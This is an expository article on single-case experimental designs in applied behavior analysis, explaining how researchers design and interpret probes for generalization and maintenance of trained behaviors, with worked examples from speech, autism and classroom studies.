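# How generalization and maintenance are measured in single-case behavioral research

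## What is a single-case experiment, and what do generalization and maintenance mean in it?

In a single-case experiment, a researcher measures one subject repeatedly under different conditions, so that the subject serves as its own control. Teachers, speech therapists and psychologists run such experiments to find out whether a particular training changes a person's behavior. For example, they may compare a child's sessions before the training with the same child's sessions during and after it, usually on a graph with a point for every session. A typical medical trial instead compares the average of a treated group with that of an untreated group. A published single-case study often has several participants, but the researcher still analyzes each one separately.

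Generalization means that the trained behavior, or a related one, occurs under conditions where nobody trained it. Maintenance means that the behavior continues after all or part of the training has ended. A child who says "r" correctly only with a speech therapist has learned something, but the parents probably want the child to say it correctly elsewhere too.

Most of the methods come from applied behavior analysis, which uses what psychologists know about learning to change behavior that matters in someone's daily life. The field's founding text is a 1968 article by Donald Baer, Montrose Wolf and Todd Risley, "Some Current Dimensions of Applied Behavior Analysis". João Vilares and Marcos Azoubel have translated it into Portuguese as *Algumas dimensões atuais da análise do comportamento aplicada* (Baer, Wolf and Risley, 2023). In *Definition and Characteristics of Applied Behavior Analysis*,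 the textbook authors Cooper, Heron and Heward call the 1968 article the most widely cited publication in the field. Baer, Wolf and Risley wanted researchers to demonstrate that their training had caused the change in behavior, and they wanted the change to last and to spread.

### Measuring one person's behavior

The researcher first defines the target behavior so that a stranger could see or hear whether it has happened. "Speaks more clearly" is too vague, but "says the 'r' correctly in the words on twenty picture cards" works once the researcher has written down what counts as correct. Baer and colleagues cared more about what people do than what they say they do, and would not accept a subject's own description of a behavior as a measure of it without independent support. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a program that teaches schoolchildren to get along with one another. The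 researcher should watch the children and count their interactions, because a questionnaire would only measure what the children say about them.

Human observers usually do the counting, and observers change too. A therapist who has spent six weeks teaching "r" may start to hear it. So a second person independently scores some of the sessions, and the researcher reports how often the two agree:

agreement (%) = 100 × agreements / (agreements + disagreements)

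If two observers give the same score to 18 of 20 words, agreement is 90%. Arredulfo, McKeown and Morrison (2026) used this formula in *Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills*, a review of studies that taught skills such as sharing and helping. The first check of their own coding of the articles gave 81.7% agreement. A high percentage can be misleading because the observers may never agree that a word was correct. If one observer hears one correct word in 20 and the other hears none, they still agree on 19 words, or 95%.

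Even good observers can't always tell why behavior changed. Baer and colleagues describe a patient who rarely dressed himself in the morning, so an attendant dressed him. An experimenter introduces a penalty for not being dressed within half an hour of waking, and the patient begins to dress himself. The penalty may have worked, or perhaps he would always have dressed within half an hour if the attendant had given him the time.

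The measurements are divided into phases, which are runs of sessions under one condition. The first phase is normally the baseline, which consists of repeated measurements before the training begins. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* includes both repeated measurement and separate phases in its definition of the method. One measurement before the training and one after it would be almost no evidence that the training worked, because scores of 4 words and then 9 might reflect a good day, or a child who was gaining a word a week anyway. Six baseline scores that stay between 3 and 5 make both explanations much harder to believe.

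### Prediction, verification and replication

A stable baseline supports a prediction that the scores will continue as they are if nothing changes. If they rise above that prediction after the researcher starts the training, the training may be the cause. Slocum, Pinkelman and colleagues (2022), in *Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations*, call this only a "potential treatment effect", because something else could have happened at the same time. They group the rival explanations by what each depends on. Maturation, which includes physical growth and ordinary schooling, depends on how many days have passed. The effects of testing, such as getting used to the cards or the observer, depend on how many sessions the child has had. A coincidental event, such as a divorce or a change of school schedule, begins to affect the scores on a particular date.

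Two further steps address these rival explanations. Verification means showing that the baseline would have continued without the training. Replication means producing the change again. The 1968 article describes two designs that do this in different ways, and both are still commonly used.

In a reversal design, the researcher introduces training (B) after a baseline phase (A), then withdraws it for a second baseline phase (A). Many studies then reintroduce the training, so the design is called ABA or ABAB. If the scores fall back toward their old level in the second A phase, this verifies the prediction. If they rise again in the second B phase, this replicates the effect. Coincidence could explain the full ABAB pattern only if something else moved the scores in the expected direction at all three phase changes. The design depends on the behavior declining when training stops, which conflicts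 with the hope that the behavior will last.

In a multiple-baseline design, the researcher staggers the start of training and does not withdraw it. The researcher takes baselines on several behaviors, settings or people, then begins training on the first while the others remain in baseline. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* gives an example in which participants start after 5, 7 and 9 days of baseline. If the remaining baselines stay flat, they verify the prediction that behavior would not change without training. Each later start that is followed by a change in that baseline is a replication. The design suits skills that people do not unlearn. Slocum and colleagues cite a survey that found it, alone or combined with other designs, in 79% of the single-case literature.

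Transfer can make the results of this design hard to interpret, a problem Slocum and colleagues credit Alan Kazdin and Steven Kopel with pointing out. Suppose the three baselines are three sounds, "r", "s" and "l", and training on "r" improves all of them. Without flat baselines for "s" and "l", the researcher can no longer tell whether the effect of training spread or an outside event improved all three sounds at once. Comparing one baseline with another works only if training affects just the trained sound while outside events affect every sound, and neither assumption is safe. Slocum and colleagues put more weight on whether each baseline changes when its own training starts. That seems right as a general rule, but it doesn't help in this case, because "s" and "l" had already improved before their training began.

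In 1968 Baer and colleagues let a study's audience judge how many repetitions were enough. Professional guidelines now set the minimum at three demonstrations of the effect, according to the SCRIBE statement. An ABA sequence provides only two, but an ABAB sequence can provide three because the scores rise, fall and rise again. A multiple baseline with three staggered starts can also provide three.

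### Reinforcement, prompts and stimulus control

Reinforcement happens when a consequence makes the behavior before it more likely to occur again. In an example from Arredulfo and colleagues, a child asks his mother for a piece of cookie, gets it, and becomes more likely to ask again. Praise works this way for many children but not for others, so the only way to know whether something reinforces a behavior is to see whether the behavior increases. A prompt is extra help that gets the behavior to occur in the first place, such as the therapist saying the word first or pointing to her own mouth.

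Stimulus control is a behavior's dependence on particular cues, such as a room, a person or a kind of prompt. *Stimulus Control Procedure for Reducing Vocal Stereotypies in an Autistic Child* gives an unusually clear example. The researchers taught a boy, Robert, not to make repetitive vocal sounds while he wore a red bracelet, and let him make them when a green card was present. In the second training session, he made the sounds in 55% of the observed intervals with the red bracelet and 80% with the green card. By the third session, the figures were 0% and 100%, so the cue now determined whether he made the sounds.

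For a child who says "r" only on Tuesdays, the therapist or her picture cards may work much like the green card, though nobody planned it. The only way to find out is to measure the child's speech somewhere else.

### What counts as generalization

Baer and colleagues illustrated the requirement with speech therapy. Improved articulation in a clinic meets it if the improvement lasts after the visits end, if people hear it at home, at school and in social settings, or if untreated words improve along with the treated ones. They did not expect these outcomes to happen automatically and told researchers to plan for them. They also did not dismiss training whose effect stayed in one setting, since the therapist can often repeat it in another.

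The speech example shows two kinds of generalization. Stimulus generalization occurs when the trained behavior appears in new settings or with new people or materials, as when the child says the practiced words correctly to a grandmother. Response generalization is a change in behaviors that nobody trained, such as the child's pronunciation of new words, or of "s" after training on "r". Baer and colleagues also imagine a child with fifteen ways of annoying his parents. Suppose the most frequent one is eliminated and the parents then deal with four more. If the last ten fade without further effort, their loss is response generalization.

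Laboratory researchers use "stimulus generalization" more narrowly than applied researchers do. *Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence*, following the psychologist Charles Catania, reserves the term for a process in which stimuli that physically resemble the training stimuli come to control the behavior. Applied researchers use it for a result, such as a child saying words taught in a clinic when in the kitchen at home, even though the two rooms don't look much alike. Another process may have produced that result, such as a parent starting to reward good speech.

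Because of that possibility, the definition needs a condition about what happens in the new place. Trevor Stokes and Baer's 1977 paper, *An Implicit Technology of Generalization*, defines generalization as the occurrence of relevant behavior outside the training conditions, provided that nobody has scheduled the same events there as in the training. If the child needs the same prompts and rewards at home as in the clinic, what happens at home is more training. Stokes and Baer allow some extra effort in the new place, as long as it is clearly less than the original training took.

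A case in Athabasca University's *Applied Behavior Analysis*, a teaching guide, illustrates this condition. Autistic children learned to respond correctly to school tasks, such as touching their own nose when asked, and each correct response earned them a few seconds of self-stimulation, such as rocking. They improved at school but could not respond correctly when their parents asked similar questions at home. After the parents learned and used the procedure, the children did as well at home as at school. This improvement at home is not generalization by Stokes and Baer's definition, because the parents had used the training procedure there. Later the children also responded correctly to grandparents and other people outside the home, who offered only praise. This is generalization, because praise, though still a consequence, is common in everyday life and involves much less than the original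 procedure.

Robert's case is harder to classify. In the last three sessions of his program, the researchers introduced new toys, different adults and, in two of the sessions, another child. But Robert still wore the red bracelet, and once he reached a criterion of five minutes, the adults still took it off and left him free to make his sounds. A strict reader of the 1977 definition would want to see what he did without this cue and reward carried over from training.

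### Why maintenance gets its own name

Stokes and Baer include time in their list of non-training conditions, so they count a behavior that lasts after training as generalized. (They also include other people's behavior, as when an untrained sibling changes along with the trained child.) Some authors still use the term this way. The 2025 case study *Parent-Implemented Telepractice Autism Intervention* describes a caregiver's continued use of a skill as "generalization across time". Many others treat maintenance as a separate outcome. Arredulfo and colleagues note that Stokes and Baer grouped the two together, but code them separately in their own review. *The Effect of Bug-in-Ear eCoaching on Pre-Service Teachers’ Implementation*, a 2025 study of coaching for trainee teachers, has maintenance sessions up to seven weeks after the coaching and separate generalization sessions in places such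 as a playground.

This section follows the later usage, in which generalization refers to new conditions and maintenance refers to the time after all or part of the training has ended. Separate terms are useful because someone who uses a single word for both is less likely to think of testing which one failed. Suppose the therapist tests the child at the grandmother's house three months after the last clinic visit, and the child doesn't say the "r" correctly. The child may never have said it correctly in that house, or may have done so for a month and then lost it everywhere. A test in the clinic during the same week would help to separate these possibilities, because a good score there would point to the setting and a bad one to the passage of time.

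### One person's behavior and other people's

A behavior change may last and spread in one child, but the same training may do nothing for the next. Whether a result holds for other people is a question about the generality of a finding. Generality is easily confused with generalization, and Johnston (1979) devoted an article, *On the Relation Between Generalization and Generality*, to the two terms. Baer and colleagues added to the confusion by using "generality" for a behavior change that lasts and spreads, and textbooks have kept their term. Here, generality always refers to findings.

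Evidence about generality comes from repeating the experiment with more people, not from adding sessions with the same person. According to *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*, the statistical power of a single-case study depends on the number of observations within the person, so a study of one individual can have plenty of power but still cannot support a claim about a population. *The benefits of single-subject research designs and multi-methodological approaches for neuroscience research* states that there is no generality at all without replication across individuals. It defends the method by arguing that group studies often need repeating for the same reason.

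Researchers distinguish direct replication, with similar people under similar conditions, from systematic replication, which deliberately changes something. *A Wearable-Based Program to Optimise Stress Regulation, Resilience, and Wellbeing*, a study plan for emergency departments, includes both. The team plans to repeat its multiple-baseline experiment among patients with mild to moderate injuries, then try the program with more severely injured patients, uninjured patients under acute stress, and the department's own staff. If the program helps the first group but not the staff, the team will have learned something about its limits that it could not have learned by taking more measurements of one patient.

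Manolov, Tanious and Fernández‐Castilla (2022), in *A proposal for the assessment of replication of effects*, found almost no worked-out methods for deciding whether a second result in single-case research repeats the first. They suggest that experts in the subject should say in advance how similar two effects have to be, since a gain of five words in one child and two in another might count as the same result for one purpose but not for another.

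## How is a generalization probe designed and run?

A generalization probe is a brief measurement under untrained conditions, normally without the prompts and rewards used in training. Stokes, Baer and Jackson ran a simple one in *Programming the Generalization of a Greeting Response* (1974). An experimenter taught four children with intellectual disabilities in an institution to greet people by waving. The study used a multiple-baseline design, and each child began to wave once their own training had started. The researchers also checked whether the children waved at more than 20 staff members who had taken no part in the training. When only one experimenter had trained them, the children usually didn't wave at these staff. After a second experimenter joined the training, they waved at the staff much more often. Without the probes, the researchers would not have known that most of the children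 had at first learned to greet only one particular person.

Torelli, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used probes on a larger scale in *Life skills evaluation in a kindergarten special education classroom*. The participants were all five children in an American kindergarten class, autistic boys aged 5 and 6 who communicated mainly with picture cards or a speech-generating tablet. Classroom staff taught them 13 skills in four units: following instructions, functional communication (asking for help, attention, an object or a break), tolerating delays and refusals, and friendship skills such as saying thank you. Three university faculty members who had never worked with the boys ran the generalization probes, mostly outside the classroom.

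### What to change and what to hold constant

A therapist who has taught a child to say "r" can probe for generalization by changing the setting (the child's kitchen), the person (a grandmother), the materials (a picture book instead of cards), the instruction ("What's this?" instead of "Say 'rabbit'") or the behavior (words the child never practiced). If she changes only one of these and the score drops, that change is the likely reason.

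*Effects of Serial Multiple Exemplar Training on Bidirectional Naming in Children* (2024), a study of how autistic children learn the names of things, varied the setting and the person separately. The researchers tested the children in new settings with the same experimenters, and with new people in the same room. *An analysis of the generalization of pretend play* (2025) changed the materials. After teaching a child to pretend with real objects, the researchers tested the same play with toy versions.

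Torelli and colleagues changed the adult, the place and most of the materials together. If a boy still asks for help when he is with a stranger in the cafeteria, that is a stronger result than if only one of these had changed. If he doesn't ask, the researchers can't tell which change was responsible. Several things usually change at once in everyday life, so a combined probe is the better test of whether training was useful. After a bad result, a researcher can test the changes one at a time.

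Even a combined probe may need to keep something familiar. Simon and Roman liked very few toys, and a boy is unlikely to ask for a toy he doesn't want, so the adults occasionally used training items in these two boys' generalization probes.

Sometimes the behavior depends on another person who is also being tested. In *Increasing Opportunities for Question-Asking in School-Aged Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Verschuur, Huskens and colleagues (2016) trained staff at a Dutch inpatient facility to create openings for autistic children to ask questions, for example by holding on to the dice when it was the child's turn. The staff practiced in one-to-one sessions, and the researchers probed in groups, at meals and during play. The improvements did not transfer to the groups. The staff had more children to attend to there, so a child who asked few questions may have had few openings.

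Drabman, Hammer and Rosenbaum (1979) drew up a "generalization map" to record what a study has tested. It sorts each measurement by whether the person, the behavior and the setting are the trained ones, and by whether the program is still running. These four yes-or-no distinctions give 16 cells. One cell is the trained behavior under training conditions, and the other 15 are different kinds of transfer. The table below places three of the studies on the map. The map has no separate category for a new adult, so one counts here as a new setting.

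| Person and behavior | Training setting, during program | New setting, during program | Training setting, after program | New setting, after program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained person, trained behavior | The training itself | Stokes, Baer and Jackson; Torelli and colleagues | Torelli and colleagues; Verschuur and colleagues | Torelli and colleagues; Verschuur and colleagues (staff) |
| Trained person, other behavior | No probe | No probe | No probe | No probe |
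| Untrained person, trained behavior | No probe | No probe | No probe | No probe |
| Untrained person, other behavior | No probe | No probe | No probe | No probe |

For example, a study could fill the third row by measuring an untrained brother's greetings. Most of the grid is empty even for the kindergarten study, which tested transfer more thoroughly than the other two. So "the skills generalized" is vague unless researchers specify which cell they mean.

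### Prompts, rewards and scoring

The researcher has to give the participant a reason to perform the behavior. To test whether a boy asks for help, an adult can give him a container he can't open and wait. Asking for attention was harder to test because the kindergarten staff found it difficult to create a situation in which a boy would want an adult's attention. Torelli and colleagues suspect that attention may not have been rewarding for these children, so a low score could mean that a boy didn't want attention rather than that he didn't know how to ask for it.

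A generalization probe normally has to be run without prompts. If an adult points to the right picture card, the score partly measures how well the child follows pointing. In the kindergarten probes, the adults gave no prompts.

Deciding what to reward during a probe is harder. Stokes and Baer's definition of generalization counts against giving the same rewards as in training, but a child who gets nothing may stop responding even though he knows what to do. In the naming study, researchers gave praise and tokens during probes for effort and attention, such as looking at the experimenter, but not for correct answers. In the pretend-play study, when two children's play was sometimes erratic or declining, the experimenter asked, "Can you show me what else you can do with the toys?" and gave no planned reward for the answer. That question is a mild prompt, so a success after it is weaker evidence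 of transfer than a success without it.

In the generalization probes, Torelli and colleagues kept both praise and the natural consequence of the skill, such as getting the container opened. The boys had received both in training, so the probes differed from training in the adult, the place and the missing prompts, but not in the reward. This is probably acceptable because each skill came up only two or three times in a probe, about every sixth session, and a friendly adult in a cafeteria would probably also help and offer praise.

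For most of the kindergarten skills, a response counted as correct if the boy gave it within 10 seconds without help. For the tolerance skills, he had to wait calmly for a set time, typically 30 seconds. A response was incorrect if he left out part of the skill, did something else, or used the skill while hitting, screaming or running off.

Each skill got two trials, and a third if the boy had succeeded once and failed once. With so few trials, luck matters a lot. Suppose a child manages a skill on half of all occasions, and one trial doesn't affect the next:

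chance of two correct trials = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

chance of two incorrect trials = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

In half of all probes, this child will appear either to have mastered the skill or never to have learned it. Torelli and colleagues combined the skills in each unit, which gave 6 to 12 trials per score. The combined score is steadier but doesn't show which skill failed.

A second observer checked 65.79% of the ordinary probe sessions but only 5.7% of the generalization probes. The two observers agreed on 98.4% of the generalization trials they both scored, but this high figure comes from very few sessions. The three adults who ran these probes were strangers to the boys, but they also co-wrote the study and knew what results the research team hoped to find. Verschuur and colleagues guarded better against biased scoring by filming the probes and giving the videos to two observers who did not know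 the study's purpose.

### When to probe, and how often

Researchers need probes before training as well as after it, because otherwise a good score may reflect a skill the child already had. Verschuur and colleagues ran three 10-minute group probes before training and three after it for each of five staff members and five children. They spread the probes in random order across breakfast, lunch, afternoon tea, dinner, and indoor and outdoor play. With a fixed order, the early probes might all have fallen at noisy dinners and the later ones during outdoor play, and the change of setting could have been mistaken for an effect of training.

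More probes show more clearly when the behavior changed, but they take time and give the child practice. Continuous baseline measurement in multiple-baseline designs has the same problem. In *Multiple-Probe Technique*, R. Don Horner and Donald Baer (1978) proposed replacing it with intermittent probes.

They had in mind skills that people learn in a sequence of steps, such as brushing teeth. A continuous baseline would measure the last step in every session until the training reached it, and the child might fail at rinsing the brush dozens of times before anyone taught it. He could get upset, or work it out by trial and error. With the multiple-probe technique, the researcher

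- probes every step once at the start,
- probes every step again each time the child masters one of them, and
- runs a short series of "true" baseline sessions on a step just before training it.

Suppose a researcher teaches five steps, and each takes ten sessions. With a continuous baseline, the researcher would measure the fifth step at least 40 times before starting to teach it. With the multiple-probe technique, the researcher would measure it once at the start, once after each of the four earlier steps, and perhaps three times in the true baseline, for a total of eight.

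The probes after each mastered step also test for transfer. If a child masters the second step and the third improves before anyone has taught it, the improvement may be response generalization, or it may occur because the child can now reach the third step for the first time. Horner and Baer therefore also wanted to know how the child performs the next step when given a chance to try it before training.

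They recommended intermittent probes where constant measurement would itself affect the behavior, where it is impractical, or where the researcher has strong reasons to expect a stable baseline. For example, a child who has never heard Portuguese will probably not start naming colors in it next week. Without such reasons, the gaps between probes are a weakness. In the naming study, a girl called Eva had only three probes during a five-week baseline, on days 1, 20 and 35. A boy called Dave had two, on days 1 and 7. The probes would have missed any rise and fall in either child's scores between those days.

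### Choosing the untrained conditions

Robert Horner, Bellamy and Colvin (1984), in *Responding in the Presence of Nontrained Stimuli*, warn against measuring generalization in one new setting or with a few randomly chosen stimuli. (Robert Horner is a different researcher from Don Horner.) Such a test does not show how far the behavior extends or rule out that an irrelevant cue produced it. For example, a good score in a grandmother's kitchen does not show that the behavior will occur in other settings.

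One way to design a generalization probe starts by defining all the situations in which the behavior is wanted. The researcher then picks untrained examples that cover the range of those situations and the different movements they require, varying irrelevant features so that none is present in every example. The researcher also includes negative examples, situations where the behavior would be wrong, and makes them as similar as possible to the situations where it would be right.

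Horner and colleagues describe a possible error in which a student learning to cross the street learns to go when somebody else starts to cross. At a busy crossing where everyone obeys the light, this student passes every probe. The error would show if the student stood still at a green light with no other pedestrians around, or followed somebody who crossed on red. They cite a 1975 experiment by Rincover and Koegel in which something similar had happened by accident. Some autistic children followed simple instructions only when particular furniture or cues from the trainer were present.

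Negative examples work best when they closely resemble the correct item. A worker with a severe intellectual disability had learned to put a resistor with red, blue and brown stripes into certain holes on a circuit board. He then put two other resistors into the same holes, one with red, green and orange stripes and one with red, brown and black stripes, because he was going by the red stripe alone. A probe using a resistor with no red stripe would probably not have revealed this, because he might well have left it out of those holes and appeared to understand the task.

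At other times the person responds to the right situation with the wrong version of the behavior. When students who had learned to use vending machines by pushing a button tried new machines with a lever to pull, they consistently pushed the lever. Pass-or-fail scoring would not distinguish them from students who had no idea how to use the machine.

An older habit can also keep a new skill from generalizing. Horner and colleagues describe an 11-year-old who did not speak and who grabbed things and yelled to get them. The student learned to ask with hand signs but kept grabbing and yelling until training took place when and where this usually happened. A probe that counted only signs would have suggested that the student hadn't learned them, whereas a record of the grabbing would have pointed to a competing habit.

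The street crosser, the resistor worker, the vending-machine users and the child who grabs could all score zero on a probe for different reasons. The researcher can tell these reasons apart only by recording what the person did instead and choosing situations in which the reasons would lead to different errors.

Ediger (2003), in *Systematic Analysis of Generalization Programming of VOCA-Mediated Greeting Responses of Adults*, included negative examples in the score. Four women with severe developmental disabilities learned to greet people with a device that spoke for them. Unfamiliar partners then tested them in four settings, under conditions that called for a greeting and conditions that did not, and Ediger calculated the difference between the two percentages. A woman who pressed the device in 90% of the trials that called for a greeting and 85% of the others would score only 5 percentage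 points, because she greeted people almost as often when no greeting was called for. All four women's greetings to unfamiliar people increased after concentrated practice and after training with several partners, but not after practice spread over time. The benefit of extra partners is consistent with what Stokes, Baer and Jackson had found with their second trainer.

### Measuring by degrees

Most probes give a score for one untrained condition, but laboratory researchers often measure how responding changes as the test conditions become less like the training conditions. They call the resulting curve a generalization gradient.

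Guttman and Kalish published a famous example of a generalization probe in *Discriminability and Stimulus Generalization* (1956). It was one of the first for pigeons, according to a graph redrawn by Tufts University. The pigeons earned food by pecking at a patch of light with a wavelength of 550 nanometers, which looks yellowish green to people. The researchers then stopped giving food and counted the pecks at other wavelengths, some close to 550 nanometers and some further away. The birds pecked most at the trained wavelength, less at nearby ones and very little at distant ones.

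A gradient can separate learners whom a single probe would lump together. Imagine two children who both say "r" correctly in 95% of words with their therapist. The therapist tests them with a new adult in the same room, then with that adult in a school corridor, and finally at a noisy family dinner:

| Test condition | Child A | Child B |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist in the clinic | 95% | 95% |
| New adult in the clinic | 90% | 25% |
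| New adult in a school corridor | 85% | 10% |
| Family dinner | 30% | 5% |

With a pass mark of 80% and a single probe at dinner, both children fail. But Child A still speaks well with a new person and in a new place, and something about the dinner causes trouble. Child B's speech already deteriorates with a new adult. If the only probe had been with the new adult in the clinic, Child A would have passed and nobody would have discovered the problem at dinner.

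A good result is responding that stays high across the situations where the behavior is wanted and drops sharply outside them, so a flatter gradient isn't always better. A pigeon that pecked equally at every color would show no loss of responding, but it would also show no sign that color affected its pecking. Pressing the greeting device whether or not anyone has called for a greeting is the same problem.

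Outside the laboratory, the main difficulty is scaling the horizontal axis, because the distance between a clinic and a family dinner has no unit as wavelength does. Horner and colleagues point out that laboratory researchers typically study simple responses to one characteristic of one stimulus, while applied researchers study complicated behavior in places where it is hard to tell which stimulus matters. A researcher could rank the probes by how many features differ from training. But for some children a new adult may matter more than a new room, new cards and a new instruction combined, so the ranking is a guess until the probes have been scored.

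### What the kindergarten probes found

Familiar staff ran the ordinary probes in the classroom's play area. The class got 0% to 40% of trials correct before teaching and 44% to 100% after, and all five boys clearly improved. The class also improved in most units in probes with unfamiliar adults, which were mostly held in other places, but made smaller gains.

Tolerating delays and refusals transferred best. Four of the five boys tolerated them with the unfamiliar adults, and Simon did so only to a limited extent. All five showed some transfer of functional communication, though Kenneth and Simon showed less than the others. The class's friendship scores in the generalization probes stayed near their level before teaching, although Kenneth, Simon and Walter showed some transfer. Roman and Brendon continued to score low.

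The low friendship scores do not necessarily mean that these skills were tied to the classroom. The boys were also weaker at them in the ordinary probes, perhaps because friendship was the last unit and they had less practice. A skill that is weak in the play area will probably be weak in the cafeteria too, which is a reason to compare each generalization score with a score from the training setting at about the same time.

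The researchers ran no generalization probes for the unit on following instructions before teaching it, and they acknowledge in their results that they therefore could not evaluate its transfer. In their discussion, however, they claim evidence of generalization for every unit except friendship, which goes too far. Elsewhere they are more careful and treat all the generalization results as descriptive, because some units had fewer than three generalization probes before teaching.

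When a boy made an error on a skill he had already learned, staff also retrained him one-to-one, usually on the next school day. Each boy had between 9 and 21 of these booster sessions, so the generalization scores during the program describe skills that staff were still retraining.

Torelli and colleagues also measured the boys' behavior outside the probes. Observers divided the school day into 10-minute intervals and noted whether any of the five boys had hit someone, hurt himself, run off, screamed or cried. This happened in an average of 61.6% of intervals during baseline and the first unit, and in 27.4% during the last two units. This kind of record covers the whole day and needs no staged situations. But no second observer checked it, and the boys were learning other things in the same classroom, so we can't attribute the decline to the program alone.

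## When does a probe result show that training has transferred?

Suppose a therapist teaches a boy to greet people. In the clinic, he greets people at 10% of opportunities before training and 90% afterwards. The therapist then runs a generalization probe on his school playground, where he greets other children at 40% of opportunities. To tell whether training had any effect there, she needs to know how often he greeted children on the playground before training.

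If he used to greet them 10% of the time, he has gained 30 percentage points on the playground, compared with 80 in the clinic. A transfer ratio summarizes this:

transfer ratio = playground gain / clinic gain = (40 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.375

If he greeted children 40% of the time before training, the playground gain and the ratio are both zero, and nothing transferred. If he greeted them 60% of the time before training, the ratio is −0.25 and he has got worse there. A therapist who probes only after training sees 40% in all of these cases.

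The ratio can mislead when the playground baseline is high or the gains are small. A boy who already greets children at 80% of opportunities on the playground can gain at most 20 points there, so if he gains 80 points in the clinic, his ratio can't exceed 0.25, however well the training transfers. If greetings rise from 10% to 20% in both places, the ratio is 1, although the boy still misses most opportunities to greet someone. It makes sense to report the starting and final percentages for both settings along with the ratio.

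The number of opportunities matters too. With ten opportunities in each playground probe, a rise from 10% to 40% means one greeting before the training and four after it. Suppose the boy hadn't changed at all and always had a 25% chance of greeting someone. He would greet no more than one child in the first probe about 24% of the time, and at least four in the second about 22% of the time:

chance of both = 0.24 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05

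So about one in twenty such boys would show a rise like this by luck. Running more probes reduces that risk.

### Probing before, after and throughout

Researchers sometimes have only the later measurement. In *Parent-Implemented Telepractice Autism Intervention*, a mother, Mediha, had learned several strategies for encouraging communication while working with her autistic son Ali. Four years later, she asked the researchers for help with his younger brother, Rami. Before giving her any new training, they found that she already used the strategies with Rami and mostly carried out every step correctly. They concluded that she had kept the skills and generalized them to a second child.

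That is probably right, but it is hard to be sure because the researchers had had no contact with her for four years and did not know what other support she had received. They also had no baseline for her with Rami, who was about a year old when the first study ended. They advise running generalization probes at least during baseline, training and follow-up, because without them it is "difficult, if not impossible" to relate a change in the new context to the training.

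The playground needs its own baseline, with the same observers, session length and rewards as the later probes. If the therapist compares 10% in the clinic before training with 40% on the playground after it, she has changed the place along with the training. The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), a US Department of Education program that rates education research, warns about this kind of comparison in version 5.0 of its handbook. It defines a confounding factor as something other than the training that changes whenever the phase changes, for every participant. Its examples include a study with one condition in a classroom and the other on a playground, and studies with a different amount of reward or a different teacher in each phase.

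Playground probes before and after the training would show whether the boy had improved there, but not why. He might have made a friend, or a new playground assistant might have started encouraging everyone to say hello. To deal with this, the therapist can train three children in the clinic, start each at a different time, and probe all of them on the playground every week. In these invented results, each figure is the average of three weekly playground probes:

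| Child | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–6 | Weeks 7–9 | Weeks 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clinic training from week 4) | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| B (clinic training from week 7) | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| C (clinic training from week 10) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

If the therapist had probed only in weeks 1 and 12, all three children would have gone from about 10% to about 40%, and a new assistant who arrived in week 4 could explain that as well as the training could. The weekly probes make the assistant an unlikely explanation, because B and C didn't improve in week 4. Each child's playground greetings rose when that child's clinic training began, so the playground data alone demonstrate the effect three times.

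Three separate coincidences could produce the same pattern. Robert Horner and Wendy Machalicek gave a hypothetical example in their commentary on the 2022 article by Slocum and colleagues. Three classrooms share one copy of an enjoyable social studies program. By chance, each teacher begins using it just when a researcher starts social skills training in that classroom, and all three classes seem to benefit from the training. Slocum, Joslyn and colleagues (2022) replied in *Revisiting an Analysis of Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple Baseline Designs* that no design with three demonstrations can rule out three perfectly timed coincidences, and that researchers don't expect it to. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that some unrelated event raises a child's greetings in the week training starts, and the events are independent, the chance of this happening for all three children is 1 in 1,000.

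Slocum and colleagues caution against taking such figures too literally, because outside events don't occur at random. Mondays differ from other weekdays, and schools change their routines at the start of a term. A therapist who begins each child's training on the first day of a new term makes a coincidence much more likely than calculated.

Even the staggered probes do not show how the clinic training changed behavior on the playground. A teacher who hears that a child has started training may begin to prompt or praise greetings at recess. The therapist would see the same rise at the same time, but under Stokes and Baer's definition some of it might be extra training in a new place. She therefore needs a record of what both the child and the adults on the playground do.

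According to the telepractice study, researchers have no specific guidelines for generalization probes, but the Clearinghouse's general rules for multiple-baseline outcomes give a rough benchmark for how many are enough. If the therapist treats playground greetings as a separate outcome, that outcome could receive the middle of the Clearinghouse's three ratings with three probes per child in each phase. For the top rating, she would normally need at least six probes before training and five after it, though three are enough in a phase where every score is identical.

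A researcher can spread the probes out, as in the multiple-probe technique, but the Clearinghouse restricts where the gaps can fall. For the top rating, each child needs probes in the first three sessions and in the three sessions just before training. A child still waiting for training also needs a probe when another child starts training or reaches a criterion set in advance. Gaps at these points would do the most harm, because an improvement that began just before training could look like a result of it.

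### When transfer spoils the comparison

In the table, the three baselines belong to different children. If the therapist instead uses three behaviors of one boy, such as greeting, saying thank you and asking to join a game, training in greeting may improve all three. As Kazdin and Kopel pointed out, the transfer she hoped for would remove the contrast she needs to show that her training caused the improvement.

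One remedy is to choose behaviors that are unlikely to affect each other. Teaching the boy to greet people probably won't improve his shoelace tying. But a new class lesson about friendship won't improve it either, so stable shoelace scores do little to rule out the lesson as the cause of his improved greetings. The therapist also doesn't learn whether the training transferred to thanking people or joining games, which is what she wanted to know.

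It is usually better to stagger the training across children and measure both trained and untrained behaviors in each child. If A, B and C each begin to say thank you only after their own greeting training starts, the therapist has replicated the spread from greeting to thanking across three children, and that spread no longer interferes with the comparison between them.

This works only if the effect doesn't also spread from child to child. Greetings are a difficult case because a child who says hello gives others a reason to say it back. If A, B and C share a playground, training A may change B. The therapist could choose children from different schools. Slocum and colleagues favor this kind of separation because a single event is then less likely to affect more than one child. But a stable baseline in one school is then weak evidence that nothing happened in another.

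Slocum and colleagues argue that stable untreated baselines are weak evidence against an outside event, even when all participants live in the same place. In their example, a group home starts serving peanut butter and jelly sandwiches for lunch. This may disrupt the behavior of residents with a mild peanut allergy and leave everyone else's unchanged. A researcher who looked only at the other residents would find no sign of an outside event.

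Longer gaps between the starting dates also help. If A's training starts in October and B's in January, an event that raises A's greetings in October can't easily explain B's improvement three months later. But if the therapist measures both children from October, B has to wait three months for training and sit through many more probes. She could avoid this by studying the children one after another, in a nonconcurrent multiple-baseline design.

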